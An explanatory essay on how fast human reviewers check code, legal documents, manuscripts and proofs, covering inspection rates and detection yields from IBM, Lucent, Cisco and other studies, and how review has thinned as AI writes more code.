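# Human Review Throughput in Code Review, Document Review, Proofreading and Proof Checking

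## What a review rate measures

In human review, a competent reader checks a finished piece of work before other people rely on it. Programmers review each other's code, lawyers review documents before handing them over in a lawsuit, copyeditors and proofreaders go through manuscripts, and mathematicians referee one another's proofs. People in each field have recorded, with varying care, how much a reader gets through in an hour and how much the reader misses.

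AI systems now write programs, reports and proofs much faster than anyone can read them. People who want to rely on this work need to know how many expert hours it would take to check, which these records can help estimate. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes one case. In 11 days, Sumner had Anthropic's Claude model translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and at its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. "How do you review a PR with +1 million lines added?", Sumner asks. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change that awaits review before it joins the main program. Sumner relied on a test suite with a million assertions and on other instances of Claude that looked for faults in the new code. Sumner read some of the output by hand, but Claude did the line-by-line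 review.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, completed a port of similar size with human review, which InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) says took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the result at 800,000 lines of Rust, an average of about 6,250 lines per pull request. These figures don't show how many hours the review took, because the 14.5 weeks also include time people spent writing instructions, running tests and waiting.

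Older records do include the hours people spent reviewing. Companies timed their code inspections, litigation teams counted documents per reviewer, editors quote their pace in pages, and mathematicians have told interviewers how long they spend on a paper. Nearly all of these records concern people reading other people's work, usually a few hundred lines or a few dozen pages at a time. Applying them to a machine's output assumes that the reading goes about as fast and that the errors are about as easy to see. The second assumption is shakier. Sumner shows three bugs from the Bun port that compiled cleanly and looked plausible.

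### Working time and elapsed time

A review rate is the number of lines, documents, words or pages one reader checks in an hour of work. Reviewer-hours are working time summed over all reviewers, so a one-hour meeting of four reviewers uses four reviewer-hours. Elapsed time is the calendar time from submission to decision. Detection yield is the share of the material's errors that a review finds.

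Suppose a mathematician submits a 30-page paper and receives the decision a year later, and the only referee spent ten hours on it. The elapsed time is a year, the reviewer effort is ten hours, and the review rate is three pages an hour. Dividing the 30 pages by the year gives one page every 12 days, which reflects how long the paper waited rather than how fast the referee read it.

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, mostly with journal editors, who said that refereeing a paper takes them eight to ten hours on average. Mathematics papers typically appear in a journal more than a year after they are posted to a preprint server, which Greiffenhagen treats as a further sign that refereeing is slow. The delay is weak evidence of working time, because it is far longer than ten hours and also includes revision by the authors and the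 journal's backlog.

Software engineers have measured both quantities on the same reviews. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 code inspections at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. A code inspection is a formal review in which each reader prepares alone and the group then meets. From the author's request to the last repair, the median inspection took 21 working days. Preparation and meetings together took a median of about 22 person-hours per 1,000 non-commentary lines, meaning lines that are neither comments nor blank. The average piece of code ran to about 300 lines, so a typical inspection used something like seven hours of work, divided among several people, in the course of a working month. (This is rough, because medians and averages do not multiply cleanly, and the hours include the author's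 own time in the meeting.)

Elapsed time and effort can move in opposite directions. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents, reports that review latency rose 3.5-fold as the reviewers gained experience, while their inline comments fell by 22 per cent. Comments are an imperfect measure of effort, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to write. Still, anyone who mistook latency for working time would conclude that scrutiny had more than tripled.

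Meta records the time to close a code change separately from the elapsed time of its review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) compares changes that an automated system handled with changes that people reviewed. The median review time was 35 per cent lower for the automated group. The paper reports a drop of "over 330%" in time to close, which cannot be a literal reduction and presumably means that the human median was several times as long. Most of the time saved was therefore waiting time. Neither measure gives the number of hours reviewers worked, and the system handled low-risk changes, which would have needed less reading anyway.

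### Four tasks that share a name

"Review" covers at least four jobs, and where and why a reader stops depends on which job they are doing.

Sorting means putting an item in the right category. A lawyer doing responsiveness review decides whether a document must go to the other side in a lawsuit or investigation. One relevant paragraph can settle that, so the lawyer need not read on. Leading mathematics journals also sort papers. Greiffenhagen (2023) describes their "quick opinions", in which senior experts judge whether a result is important before anyone checks whether it is correct.

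A copyeditor corrects the wording while reading, so the billed hours cover both finding and fixing errors, and the text improves even if some errors remain. The same is true of post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's translation.

Programmers inspect code to produce a list of defects, or places where the program will misbehave. Nobody expects the list to be complete, because testing comes afterwards.

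Certifying requires a judgement on the whole work. A referee has to decide whether a theorem follows from its proof, and one gap that nobody can fill invalidates a proof with 50 sound pages. Referees fall short of this ideal in practice. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed wanted referees to convince themselves that a result was most likely true, and many referees concentrate on the key steps and never read line by line. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof checking, describes the check for correctness as slow and never a guarantee.

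A review speed that is adequate for finding bugs may be far too fast for certifying that none remain. Suppose a work contains five errors and a reader has a 60 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. On average the reader catches three, which is useful to a programmer, but the chance of catching all five is only about 8 per cent (0.6⁵). If the work is a proof with a single fatal gap, the same reader passes it as sound four times in ten.

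A review rate in pages doesn't show what the reviewer was checking for. One referee in Greiffenhagen's collection reported reading 53 dense pages "over several months". A proofreader could mark the spelling and punctuation of the same pages within days, so neither pace would help predict the other.

Reviewers also mix tasks within a single session. Porter and colleagues classified the issues from Lucent's inspection meetings and found that only 18 per cent were true defects, meaning faults that broke a requirement or the design or made the program inefficient. Another 60 per cent led to changes for readability or coding style, and 22 per cent led to no change. These are shares of issues, not of time, but they suggest that a code inspection rate includes a good deal of correcting as well as searching for bugs.

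### From a rate to a number of hours

Once the task is fixed, a simple formula turns a rate into a cost:

H = n(pS/r + F) + wS

H is the total working time in hours. S is the size of the work, r the review rate, n the number of readers and p the number of times each reader reads the work. F is the time each reader needs to learn the context, such as what the program is for or which earlier theorems a proof depends on. The last term, w, is the repair time per unit of size. It is outside the bracket because a fault needs repair only once, however many people read the work.

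Suppose two readers each make one pass through 1,000 lines of code at 200 lines an hour, spend one hour on context and do no repair. Each spends 1,000/200 = 5 hours reading, or 6 hours with context, so the review takes 12 reviewer-hours. That total excludes waiting time, so it is the same whether the readers finish within a day or the code first waits three weeks for them. A second pass at the same rate would raise the total to 22 reviewer-hours, as would slowing the single pass to 100 lines an hour. The formula can't be used to predict which of the two would catch more errors.

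In this calculation every reader reads everything, but teams would probably divide a very large work. If the two readers each read 500 lines, the reading takes 5 hours in all and learning the context still takes 2, so the total drops to 7 hours. However, only one person then reads each line, and both may miss an error in how the halves fit together.

Context time affects the measured rate most for small pieces. A reader who works at 200 lines an hour needs only 15 minutes to read a 50-line change, but an hour of context brings the total to an hour and a quarter. Dividing lines by total time then gives 40 lines an hour, a fifth of the actual reading speed. For large works, the difficulty is that the context time F is unlikely to stay at one hour when the program has half a million lines and no human author to explain it.

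Published rates also differ in what they count. The University of Washington course slide *Inspection rate* lists 500 statements an hour for the opening overview of an inspection, 125 for individual preparation and 90 to 125 for the review meeting. At these rates, all three stages take one person between 9 and 11 hours for 500 statements. Four people spend about 40 hours, which is the total on the slide. The rate is thus 125 statements an hour for one person's preparation, but 12.5 statements per reviewer-hour for the whole procedure. A million lines would take 4 person-years if only one person's preparation is counted, and 40, the figure on the slide, if the whole procedure is counted.

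The formula is linear in S, so twice the code means twice the reading time. The hours may well increase in that proportion, but reviewers can't sustain the same attention throughout. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which draws on a software vendor's data, reports that the number of defects found per 1,000 lines fell steeply once a review covered more than 200 lines. Tired or hurried readers seem the more likely explanation, though larger changes might contain fewer bugs per line. A rate from small reviews would apply to a large work only if the work were reviewed in many short sittings.

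### Why a rate needs a yield

A reader or an employer can change r more easily than any other quantity in the formula. Reviewing 1,000 lines can take five hours or one, but the faster review usually has a lower detection yield. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) from a scheme in which developers review their own work. The review rate affected the share of defects removed even after they accounted for the developer's ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews caught more than half of the defects.

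Slower review tends to find more defects, but there are exceptions. In a dissertation on related data, *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, Paulk (2005) found that yield generally improved as reading slowed, but could not identify a best speed. In 162 inspections from one long-established maintenance project, those faster than the recommended pace removed an average of 72 per cent of defects and the slower ones 61 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Paulk suspects that the project's many other quality controls made up for any weakness in a single inspection. Reviewers may also have read quickly because they already knew the code well, in which case their speed did no harm.

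A growing volume of work pushes r upwards. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V grows and C does not, an institution must leave some outputs unread or cut L. The paper cites evidence from patent offices that when examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less often valid.

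A rate alone can make a worse review look like a better one. AgileConnection gives a rule of thumb of at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines of new code. Suppose a reader reviews 1,000 lines containing 50 defects at 200 lines an hour and finds 25 of them in five hours. Suppose that at 400 lines an hour the reader would find only 30 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration, which is 15 defects in two and a half hours. The faster review covers more lines per hour and finds more defects per hour (six against five), but it leaves 35 defects in the program instead of 25.

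Yields are harder to measure than rates, because nobody knows how many errors a real work contains. Porter and colleagues considered estimating the total from the overlap between readers, a method biologists use to count animals. If two readers find ten defects each and five are the same, the estimate is 10 × 10/5 = 20 defects. At Lucent, the readers often found entirely different defects, which left no overlap to divide by, so the researchers dropped the method. Following the code through testing and customer use gives a better total, but only long after the review, and some defects never surface.

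*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* cites work by Löwe showing that measures of agreement between referees cannot show whether they judge correctness reliably, since two people who overlook the same gap agree completely. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors, so that they know in advance how many errors there are to find, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones.

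## Industry records of code inspection

The company records begin at IBM with Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. It set out a procedure for reading programs before testing, with a working rate for each stage. The rates came from systems programming, which covers operating systems and similar software that other programs depend on.

### Fagan's procedure and its rates

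Fagan's usual team has four members: a moderator, the program's designer, the coder who wrote it and a tester. The moderator runs the inspection and preferably comes from another project. A team inspects the program once as a detailed design and again as code, after it first compiles without errors. Each inspection has up to five steps:

1. Overview: the designer explains the program to the whole team. Code inspections skip this step, because the team already knows the design.
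2. Preparation: each person studies the material alone. Fagan expected people to learn the program at this stage and to find relatively few errors.
3. Meeting: one member paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. The moderator notes each error and stops the team from discussing how to fix it.
4. Rework: the author corrects the errors.
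5. Follow-up: the moderator checks the corrections. If they affect more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

For systems code, Fagan gives 125 lines an hour for preparation, 150 lines an hour for the meeting and 16 hours of rework per 1,000 lines. The lines are non-commentary lines, and the rates describe how fast the team moves through the code, so each member's time counts separately. For 1,000 lines, a team of four therefore uses

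4 × (1,000/125 + 1,000/150) = 4 × (8 + 6.7) ≈ 59 reviewer-hours.

Rework brings the total to about 75 hours. Follow-up comes on top, and Fagan gives no rate for it.

Fagan's own total is higher, at 90 to 100 people-hours for a team of four, from overview to follow-up, for design and code inspections alike. Only the design rates add up to this. A design inspection covers 500 lines an hour in the overview, 100 in preparation and 130 in the meeting, and needs 20 hours of rework per 1,000 lines, so 1,000 lines take 4 × (2 + 10 + 7.7) + 20 ≈ 99 people-hours. The total therefore seems to describe design inspections, and if the table is right, applying that total to code overstates the time needed by a fifth to a third.

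Fatigue limits how many of these hours a team can work in a day. Fagan observed that most teams find fewer errors after two hours but recover after a different activity, so he allowed two two-hour meetings a day, enough to cover 600 lines at 150 lines an hour. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), a manual for companies that wanted to adopt the method, adds that inspectors can probably manage no more than four hours of preparation a day, or 500 lines. A team that did nothing else would need almost four working days to inspect 1,000 lines, with two days for preparation and nearly two for meetings.

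Fagan argued that code inspection saves more time than it takes. In a trial on part of an operating system, it saved a net 51 programmer-hours per 1,000 lines, because errors take much more work to fix when they are found late. The saving depends on how many errors the code contains and how much work they would have required later, so it does not reduce the hours someone must spend reading.

Both documents present the rates as planning figures. Fagan calls them conservative and warns that IBM's results cannot represent every situation. The manual tells each company to replace the published rates with rates from its own records.

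### Two application programs

Fagan also reports much higher inspection speeds for an ordinary business program. In 1975 two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote 4,439 COBOL statements, and teams of three to five people inspected the design and the code. The teams prepared for code inspections at 709 lines an hour and covered 539 lines an hour in the meetings. At those rates, a team of four would spend about 13 reviewer-hours per 1,000 lines, less than a quarter of the figure for systems code.

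The Aetna inspections found 82 per cent of the errors discovered by the end of six months' use. Testing found the other 18 per cent, and users reported none. The 82 per cent covers design and code inspections together, so it doesn't show the yield of code inspection alone. It is also an upper limit on the share of all errors that the inspections found, because the total omits any still undiscovered after six months.

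For systems software, Fagan reports one case in which design and code inspections together found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development. The Aetna teams read several times faster than the rates for systems software and found a larger share of the errors. The most likely reason is that the COBOL program was simpler, since simple code is quick to read and its errors are probably easier to see.

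IBM's manual includes a fuller record of another application project, in which a team inspected 5,711 lines of code. Preparation and meetings took 305 person-hours, including the moderator's time, or about 53 person-hours per 1,000 lines. The team prepared at 125 lines an hour and covered 225 lines an hour in meetings. The preparation rate was the same as Fagan's for systems code, so business software is not always faster to inspect. According to the manual, some unusually long modules may have slowed preparation.

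Code inspections on this project found 241 errors, 94 of them major. Unit testing then found 41 more, system testing found 11, and none appeared in the first six months of operation. If those 52 errors were all major and already in the code when the team read it, code inspection alone caught 94 of 146 major errors, a yield of 64 per cent. The manual gives no time for the rework, but elsewhere it uses an assumed hour for each major error. That would add about 16 hours per 1,000 lines, the same figure as in Fagan's table.

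Records like these are easy to misread when they are repeated without their units. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) collects published figures from many companies. It lists a "small warehouse-inventory system" whose code took 7.9 hours of preparation and 4.4 hours of meetings per 1,000 lines. The system's design and code figures match those of IBM's application project so closely that the two are almost certainly the same project. If so, the total of 12.3 hours is one participant's time, and the whole team spent 53 hours.

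The same collection includes data from a developer of government systems that inspected 249,000 lines of code, with 4.91 hours of preparation and 3.32 hours of meetings per 1,000 lines. If these are also hours per participant, a team of four spent about 33 reviewer-hours per 1,000 lines, compared with about 8 if they are team totals.

The yields in the collection range from 19 per cent at Hewlett-Packard to 93 per cent for an IBM program of 6,271 lines. Several fall in the middle, including 58 per cent at the computer maker ICL, 64 per cent for code inspections on a real-time system of 700,000 lines, and around 70 per cent at Bull. The Hewlett-Packard figure counts only defects that testing could also have found, so it isn't comparable with the rest. Briand and colleagues expected their data to come from companies that had some success with inspections. Firms that tried inspections and gave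 them up are probably missing, so the typical yield may be lower than the collection suggests.

### How much effort to put in

A manager who knows only the standard rate can't tell how much an extra hour of reading would improve an inspection. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, tried to work this out from its own records. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) uses data from several hundred code inspections and later testing to relate effort per 1,000 lines to the effectiveness of the inspection. Bell Labs used the model to set guidelines for preparation effort and inspection pace.

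The developers of Bell Labs' 5ESS telephone exchange had inspected code since 1983 and were by then collecting data on a larger scale. *Using Statistical Techniques to Improve the Code Inspection Process* (1989) uses data from more than 900 of their inspections to determine how much preparation inspectors needed and how fast they should go. *Statistical quality control applied to code inspections* (Christenson, Huang and Lamperez, 1990) describes how the project then tracked preparation effort and other measures on control charts. These charts plot each measure over time between limits, so that a manager notices when an inspection falls far outside the usual range.

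*Statistical Quality Control Applied to Code Inspections* also reports that the number of coding errors found per 1,000 lines in later phases of development fell with each successive release. Better inspections would produce this decline, but the developers were also receiving training and gaining experience with the product, and either could have led them to make fewer errors in the first place.

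McCann's *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?* gives a model of this kind with all its numbers, based on a project at the defence company Lockheed Martin. Let R be the number of lines divided by the team's total hours of preparation. Inspection finds a fraction 1 − 0.00075R of the discovered defects, which is 92.5 per cent at 100 lines per hour and 77.5 per cent at 300. Preparation and meetings together take about four hours for every hour of preparation. The code contains 40 defects per 1,000 lines, and each takes 4 hours to fix if inspection finds it or 20 if testing does.

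Slower reading raises the cost of inspection, and faster reading raises the cost of testing. Per line, the part of the total that depends on R is

4/R + (20 − 4) × 0.04 × 0.00075 × R.

This is smallest when R = √(4/(16 × 0.04 × 0.00075)) ≈ 91 lines per hour of preparation. At that pace the team spends about 44 hours per 1,000 lines on preparation and meetings, and finds 93 per cent of the defects. If a late defect takes 40 hours of work instead of 20, the best pace drops to about 61 lines per hour. Because the best pace falls as missed errors become more serious, people who check dangerous systems have reason to read more slowly than people who check office software.

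The formula is more reliable than the numbers in it. To protect confidential data, McCann published simulated figures with the same characteristics as the real ones. The slope of 0.00075 also comes from comparing inspections that happened to go at different speeds, and those inspections may have differed in other ways.

### Testing the advice to read 200 lines an hour

Reviewers have long heard that they should read no more than 200 lines an hour. Kemerer and Paulk tested this advice on programs from the Personal Software Process, a method that developers learn in a course by writing a series of small programs. The developers record how long each activity takes and every defect they find. Working alone, they review each program's design and then its code before compiling and testing it.

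Researchers can use these logs to calculate what share of the defects a review removed, because compiling and testing reveal many of those it missed. Kemerer and Paulk analysed their two sets of programs with both ordinary regression and a mixed model, adjusting for the developer's ability and other features of the process. The mixed model accounts for differences between developers and for the fact that each wrote several programs.

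The review rate mattered in both analyses. Reviewing at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two-thirds in design reviews. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later analysis of data from the same course, reports that design reviews caught 53 per cent of design defects, a figure not limited to slow reviews.

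The course has an advantage over company records because its developers worked on a common set of assignments. Difficulty therefore varied less than in a company, where one person may inspect a report generator and another an operating system. The developers were also working professionals.

These self-reviews are a poor model of other kinds of review. The developers read their own code, so they spent no time learning what it was for, and a developer who has misunderstood a requirement will probably misread the code in the same way. The programs were short exercises that nobody would use afterwards, and defects that the course's tests didn't trigger were not counted. Someone reviewing a large program they didn't write would need more time and might find more or fewer defects.

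Paulk found that an organisation can perform peer reviews consistently and still read faster than recommended. A company's statement that it inspects all its code therefore doesn't show how many hours it spends on inspection.

### The Cisco study

Formal inspection never became routine in most of the industry. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* reports that adoption was low and that developers and organisations complained about the time and cost. Many teams turned to lighter review, in which colleagues read a change on screen and write comments without meeting. This was the forerunner of today's pull requests.

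The best-known figures for this lighter style come from Cisco, a maker of network equipment. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software before it entered the shared code. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The review software, Code Collaborator, automatically recorded lines, person-hours and defects. Jason Cohen, founder of Smart Bear, which sold the software, told Dr. Dobb's that the developers held no meetings and used no printouts or stopwatches.

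In its summary of the results, which AgileConnection published, Smart Bear advises reviewers to read 200 to 400 lines at a time, stay below 300 to 500 lines an hour and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It concludes that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

Smart Bear supplied the software, ran the analysis and had a product to sell. Conley wrote in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the account read a bit like a sales pitch. The commercial interest gives most reason to doubt the claim that light reviews work as well as formal ones. It gives less reason to doubt the advice on pace, which requires customers to spend more time and is close to what Kemerer and Paulk tested.

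The study's totals imply that much of the code was reviewed in larger pieces than the study recommends. Dividing 3.2 million lines by 2,500 reviews gives an average of 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. At 300 to 500 lines an hour, a review of that size would take one person 2.6 to 4.3 hours, far beyond the 90-minute limit. A few enormous changes could produce this average even if most reviews were small, but those changes would then contain much of the code.

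A second difficulty is that the study measures a review's effectiveness by its defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. A low density can mean that the reviewer missed most of the defects or that there were few to find. In about 15 per cent of the reviews, the author had added explanatory notes beforehand, and the reviewers found barely any defects. Writing the notes might have led authors to catch their own mistakes, or reading them might have made the reviewers less careful. Smart Bear read through 300 of these reviews, saw many reviewers disputing the notes and looking elsewhere in the code, and concluded that the code had fewer defects.

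That check was sensible, but AgileConnection describes no similar one for large or fast reviews, where it takes the low density as a sign of poor reading.

### The cost per thousand lines

Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, analysed 340 reviews at Lucent's optical networking centre in Nuremberg, including 101 code reviews. The median code review covered 1,450 lines and took 8 person-hours, including the meeting, usually with three reviewers. Dividing these medians gives about 5.5 reviewer-hours per 1,000 lines, though this may differ from the median rate for individual reviews.

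The table puts these records in the same unit and excludes rework. It also includes Lucent's compiler project, the source of the previous section's median of 22 person-hours.

| Record | Readers | Reviewer-hours per 1,000 lines | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan, systems code | 4 | 59 | About two-thirds in one case, with design inspection |
| IBM, application project | Team and moderator | 53 | About 64% of major errors |
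| McCann, cheapest pace | Not fixed | 44 | 93%, from simulated data |
| Lucent compiler project | 1 to 4 per meeting | 22 | Unknown |
| Fagan, Aetna program | 3 to 5 (4 assumed) | 13 | 82%, with design inspection |
| Laitenberger and colleagues | Usually 3 | 5.5 | Unknown |
| Kemerer and Paulk, at 200 lines an hour | 1, the author | 5 | More than half |
| AgileConnection, at 300 to 500 lines an hour | 1 | 2 to 3.3 | Unknown |

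The highest total reviewer time is nearly 30 times the lowest, but reading speed explains only a small part of this gap. Fagan's four inspectors each go through the code twice, once alone and once in the meeting, so they read 1,000 lines eight times in all, at about seven hours per reading. A developer in the Personal Software Process reads the same amount once, in five hours. Each of Fagan's readings therefore takes less than 50% longer, and most of the remaining gap comes from the number of people and passes.

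The Nuremberg figure is different because the reading itself was fast. If three people shared the work and spent half or two-thirds of it on preparation, each read roughly 800 to 1,100 lines an hour, about the speed at which Smart Bear doubts that reviewers are really looking at the code. Yet these reviews found an average of 7 defects per 1,000 lines, not far below the 9 that Laitenberger and colleagues cite for another telecommunications company, Alcatel. Some of the code may have been old, with only a few changes. If the reviewers skipped the unchanged lines, their true pace was slower.

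In this table, spending more hours per 1,000 lines is not associated with finding a higher share of errors. Four Fagan inspectors spent more than ten times as long as a lone developer, and the shares differ by perhaps ten or fifteen percentage points. The errors counted were different, though, because IBM's count includes those found during system testing and months of use, while the course's count ends when a small exercise passes its tests.

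### Slow reading or difficult code

In industry records of code inspection, slower reviews commonly find more defects per line. Difficult code could produce this pattern even if slowing down has no benefit, because it contains more errors and takes longer to read. Reviewers and managers have usually concluded from the pattern that people should review more slowly.

Inspection records can make slow reading look more effective than it is, because harder code may both contain more errors and take longer to read. Suppose a reader catches half the errors in any module. An easy module of 300 lines contains 6 errors and takes one hour to read, while a hard module of the same length contains 24 and takes three hours. The reader finds 10 defects per 1,000 lines in the easy module, at 300 lines an hour, and 40 per 1,000 in the hard one, at 100 lines an hour. The yield was 50 per cent both times, but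 a manager who plotted the two reviews would conclude that slow reading finds four times as many defects.

Difficulty probably has the opposite effect on the share of errors found. Errors in intricate code are harder to see, so slow reviews of such code may catch a smaller share than quick reviews of simple code. Fagan's two cases fit this pattern: the fast Aetna inspections caught a larger share than the slow systems inspections. A company that compared review speeds only by the share of errors found could therefore underestimate the value of reading slowly.

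Finding errors also takes time, as Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) pointed out in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* when they returned to Lucent's 88 compiler inspections. A reader who notices a problem stops to understand it and write it down, and in a meeting each problem can start a discussion. So long preparation may be a result of finding many defects as well as a cause. Porter and colleagues raised this point specifically against advice that reviewers should spend at least a set amount of time.

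Porter and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.26) between preparation time and the number of defects a reader found. Meeting length correlated more strongly with the number of defects found in the meeting (0.57), as one would expect if discussing each defect prolongs the meeting. They left both times out of their statistical model because they couldn't separate cause from effect. The code's size, the part of the compiler it belonged to and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation in defects found. Readers reported their own preparation times, though earlier studies at the company had found such reports to be within about 20 per cent of observed times.

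Size creates another problem, partly because of arithmetic. Defect density is defects divided by lines, and review rate is lines divided by hours, so a large change lowers the density and raises the rate even if the reviewer behaves no differently. Laitenberger and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier Bell Labs analysis for having size on both sides of its equation.

This would do no harm if every line were equally likely to contain an error, but small pieces of code seem to need more correction per line. In a Java system of over 200,000 statements, McCann found that revisions per line were roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the size of a class, a unit of Java code, so a class four times as large had about half as many revisions per line. Revisions are only a rough guide to defects, but if changes follow the same pattern, a careful reviewer at Cisco would have recorded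 a lower defect density in large changes than in small ones.

Kelly, Sherif and Hops, in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, examined 203 inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds spacecraft for NASA. Of these, 34 were inspections of code. As is usual, inspections that covered more pages found fewer defects per page, and so did those with faster meetings. But requirements documents had a significantly higher defect density than code. If teams read requirements more slowly or in smaller portions, the type of document would explain some of the apparent effect of speed.

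Laitenberger and colleagues used path analysis, a set of linked regressions based on an assumed order of causes, to try to separate the effects of size and preparation effort on the number of defects found. They assumed that size affects both effort and defects, and that effort also affects defects. For code reviews, the standardised coefficient from effort to defects was 0.56, while the direct coefficient from size was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Effort also mattered more than size in reviews of specifications and designs. Extra effort brought diminishing returns.

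This makes it unlikely that size alone explains the link between effort and defects. It does not answer the objection about cause and effect, because the diagram has no arrow from defects back to effort. The analysis also did not account for the code's complexity or whether it was new or modified, both of which the researchers name as likely sources of the remaining variation. They could not tell whether the gain came from adding reviewers or from each one working longer.

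To isolate the effect of speed, a study would have to compare readers of equal ability on code of equal size and difficulty, and measure the share of errors they found. It would also need to separate the time spent looking for errors from the time spent recording and discussing them.

Kemerer and Paulk provide the best reason in these records to believe that reading more slowly helps. They adjusted for developers' ability, used the share of defects removed, and studied developers working on common assignments. However, the developers chose their own pace, and someone who found a program confusing could both slow down and make more mistakes. The Bell Labs model has the advantage of using later test results. The Cisco summary describes no adjustment for the reviewer or for the difficulty of the code.

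AgileConnection reports that reviewers' speeds at Cisco varied widely even when the authors, reviewers, files and sizes were similar, so something other than the code was affecting their pace. This counts against difficulty as the whole explanation. If defects found also varied with speed within those similar reviews, difficulty could hardly be the cause, but AgileConnection does not report that comparison.

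An experimenter could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning each reviewer a reading speed. Porter and colleagues randomly assigned team sizes and reviewers at Lucent, but let each reviewer decide how long to prepare.

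## Code review records and surveys since AI began writing code

Most programmers today review each other's pull requests rather than take part in the formal inspections that produced most of the rates in the previous section. Since 2025, AI has written a growing share of the code in those pull requests. The software that handles them logs every approval and comment, so researchers can follow hundreds of thousands of reviews, but it doesn't record how long anyone spent reading.

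### From inspection to pull requests

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes modern code review as a lightweight alternative to inspection. The code's author or a program picks one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines when they have time. The author replies or revises the code, and this continues until someone accepts the change or closes it.

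A pull request may be read only once, whereas Fagan's team of four gave each line eight readings. Review was often thin even before AI began writing code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) notes that human-written pull requests frequently received little substantive feedback.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a baseline for the size of pull requests at one software company. In early 2025, when few pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, the median one changed 35 lines, and 31 per cent changed ten lines or fewer. At 200 lines an hour, the pace that Kemerer and Paulk tested, 35 lines take about ten minutes to review, plus the time needed to learn the context. The baseline does not include the time people spent reviewing, because the company's logs contain no reviewing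 hours.

### A company that doubled its output

He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within twelve months. The company met the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the AI label, and the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

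The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests for each of them. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

He and colleagues also separated reviews with a written comment from silent approvals, which have none. The share of pull requests with a commented review fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share with a silent approval stayed near 50 per cent. Because the number of pull requests had tripled, the median reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals as before. The median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month.

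The table below turns these percentages into counts. It starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assumes that all the earlier percentages apply to those months.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.1 times |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 1.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 6 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 2.1 times |

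People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, and nearly all of that increase came from having more reviewers. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew ninefold.

Merging also took longer. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more from the first saved version of the code to the merge. This figure later fell only because more of the work skipped careful review. Among pull requests that received a commented review, the same measure was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human review, not by reviewing faster.

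Reviewers didn't let AI-written changes through more easily than others. After June 2025, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, against 41 for the rest. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge and drew about 9 per cent more human comments. They were just as likely to get a human review and went through no more rounds of revision.

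He and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers engaged more with AI-written code. The longer time is weak evidence for that, because it includes waiting. The extra comments are more direct evidence, but the difference is small and less stable across the researchers' statistical models. AI-written changes may also be harder in ways that line count doesn't capture.

These comparisons are consistent with the fall in human review. Everyone at the company depended on the same overloaded reviewers, so human review fell for AI-written and other changes alike. The drop therefore appears when comparing 2025 with 2026, but not when comparing two pull requests from the same month.

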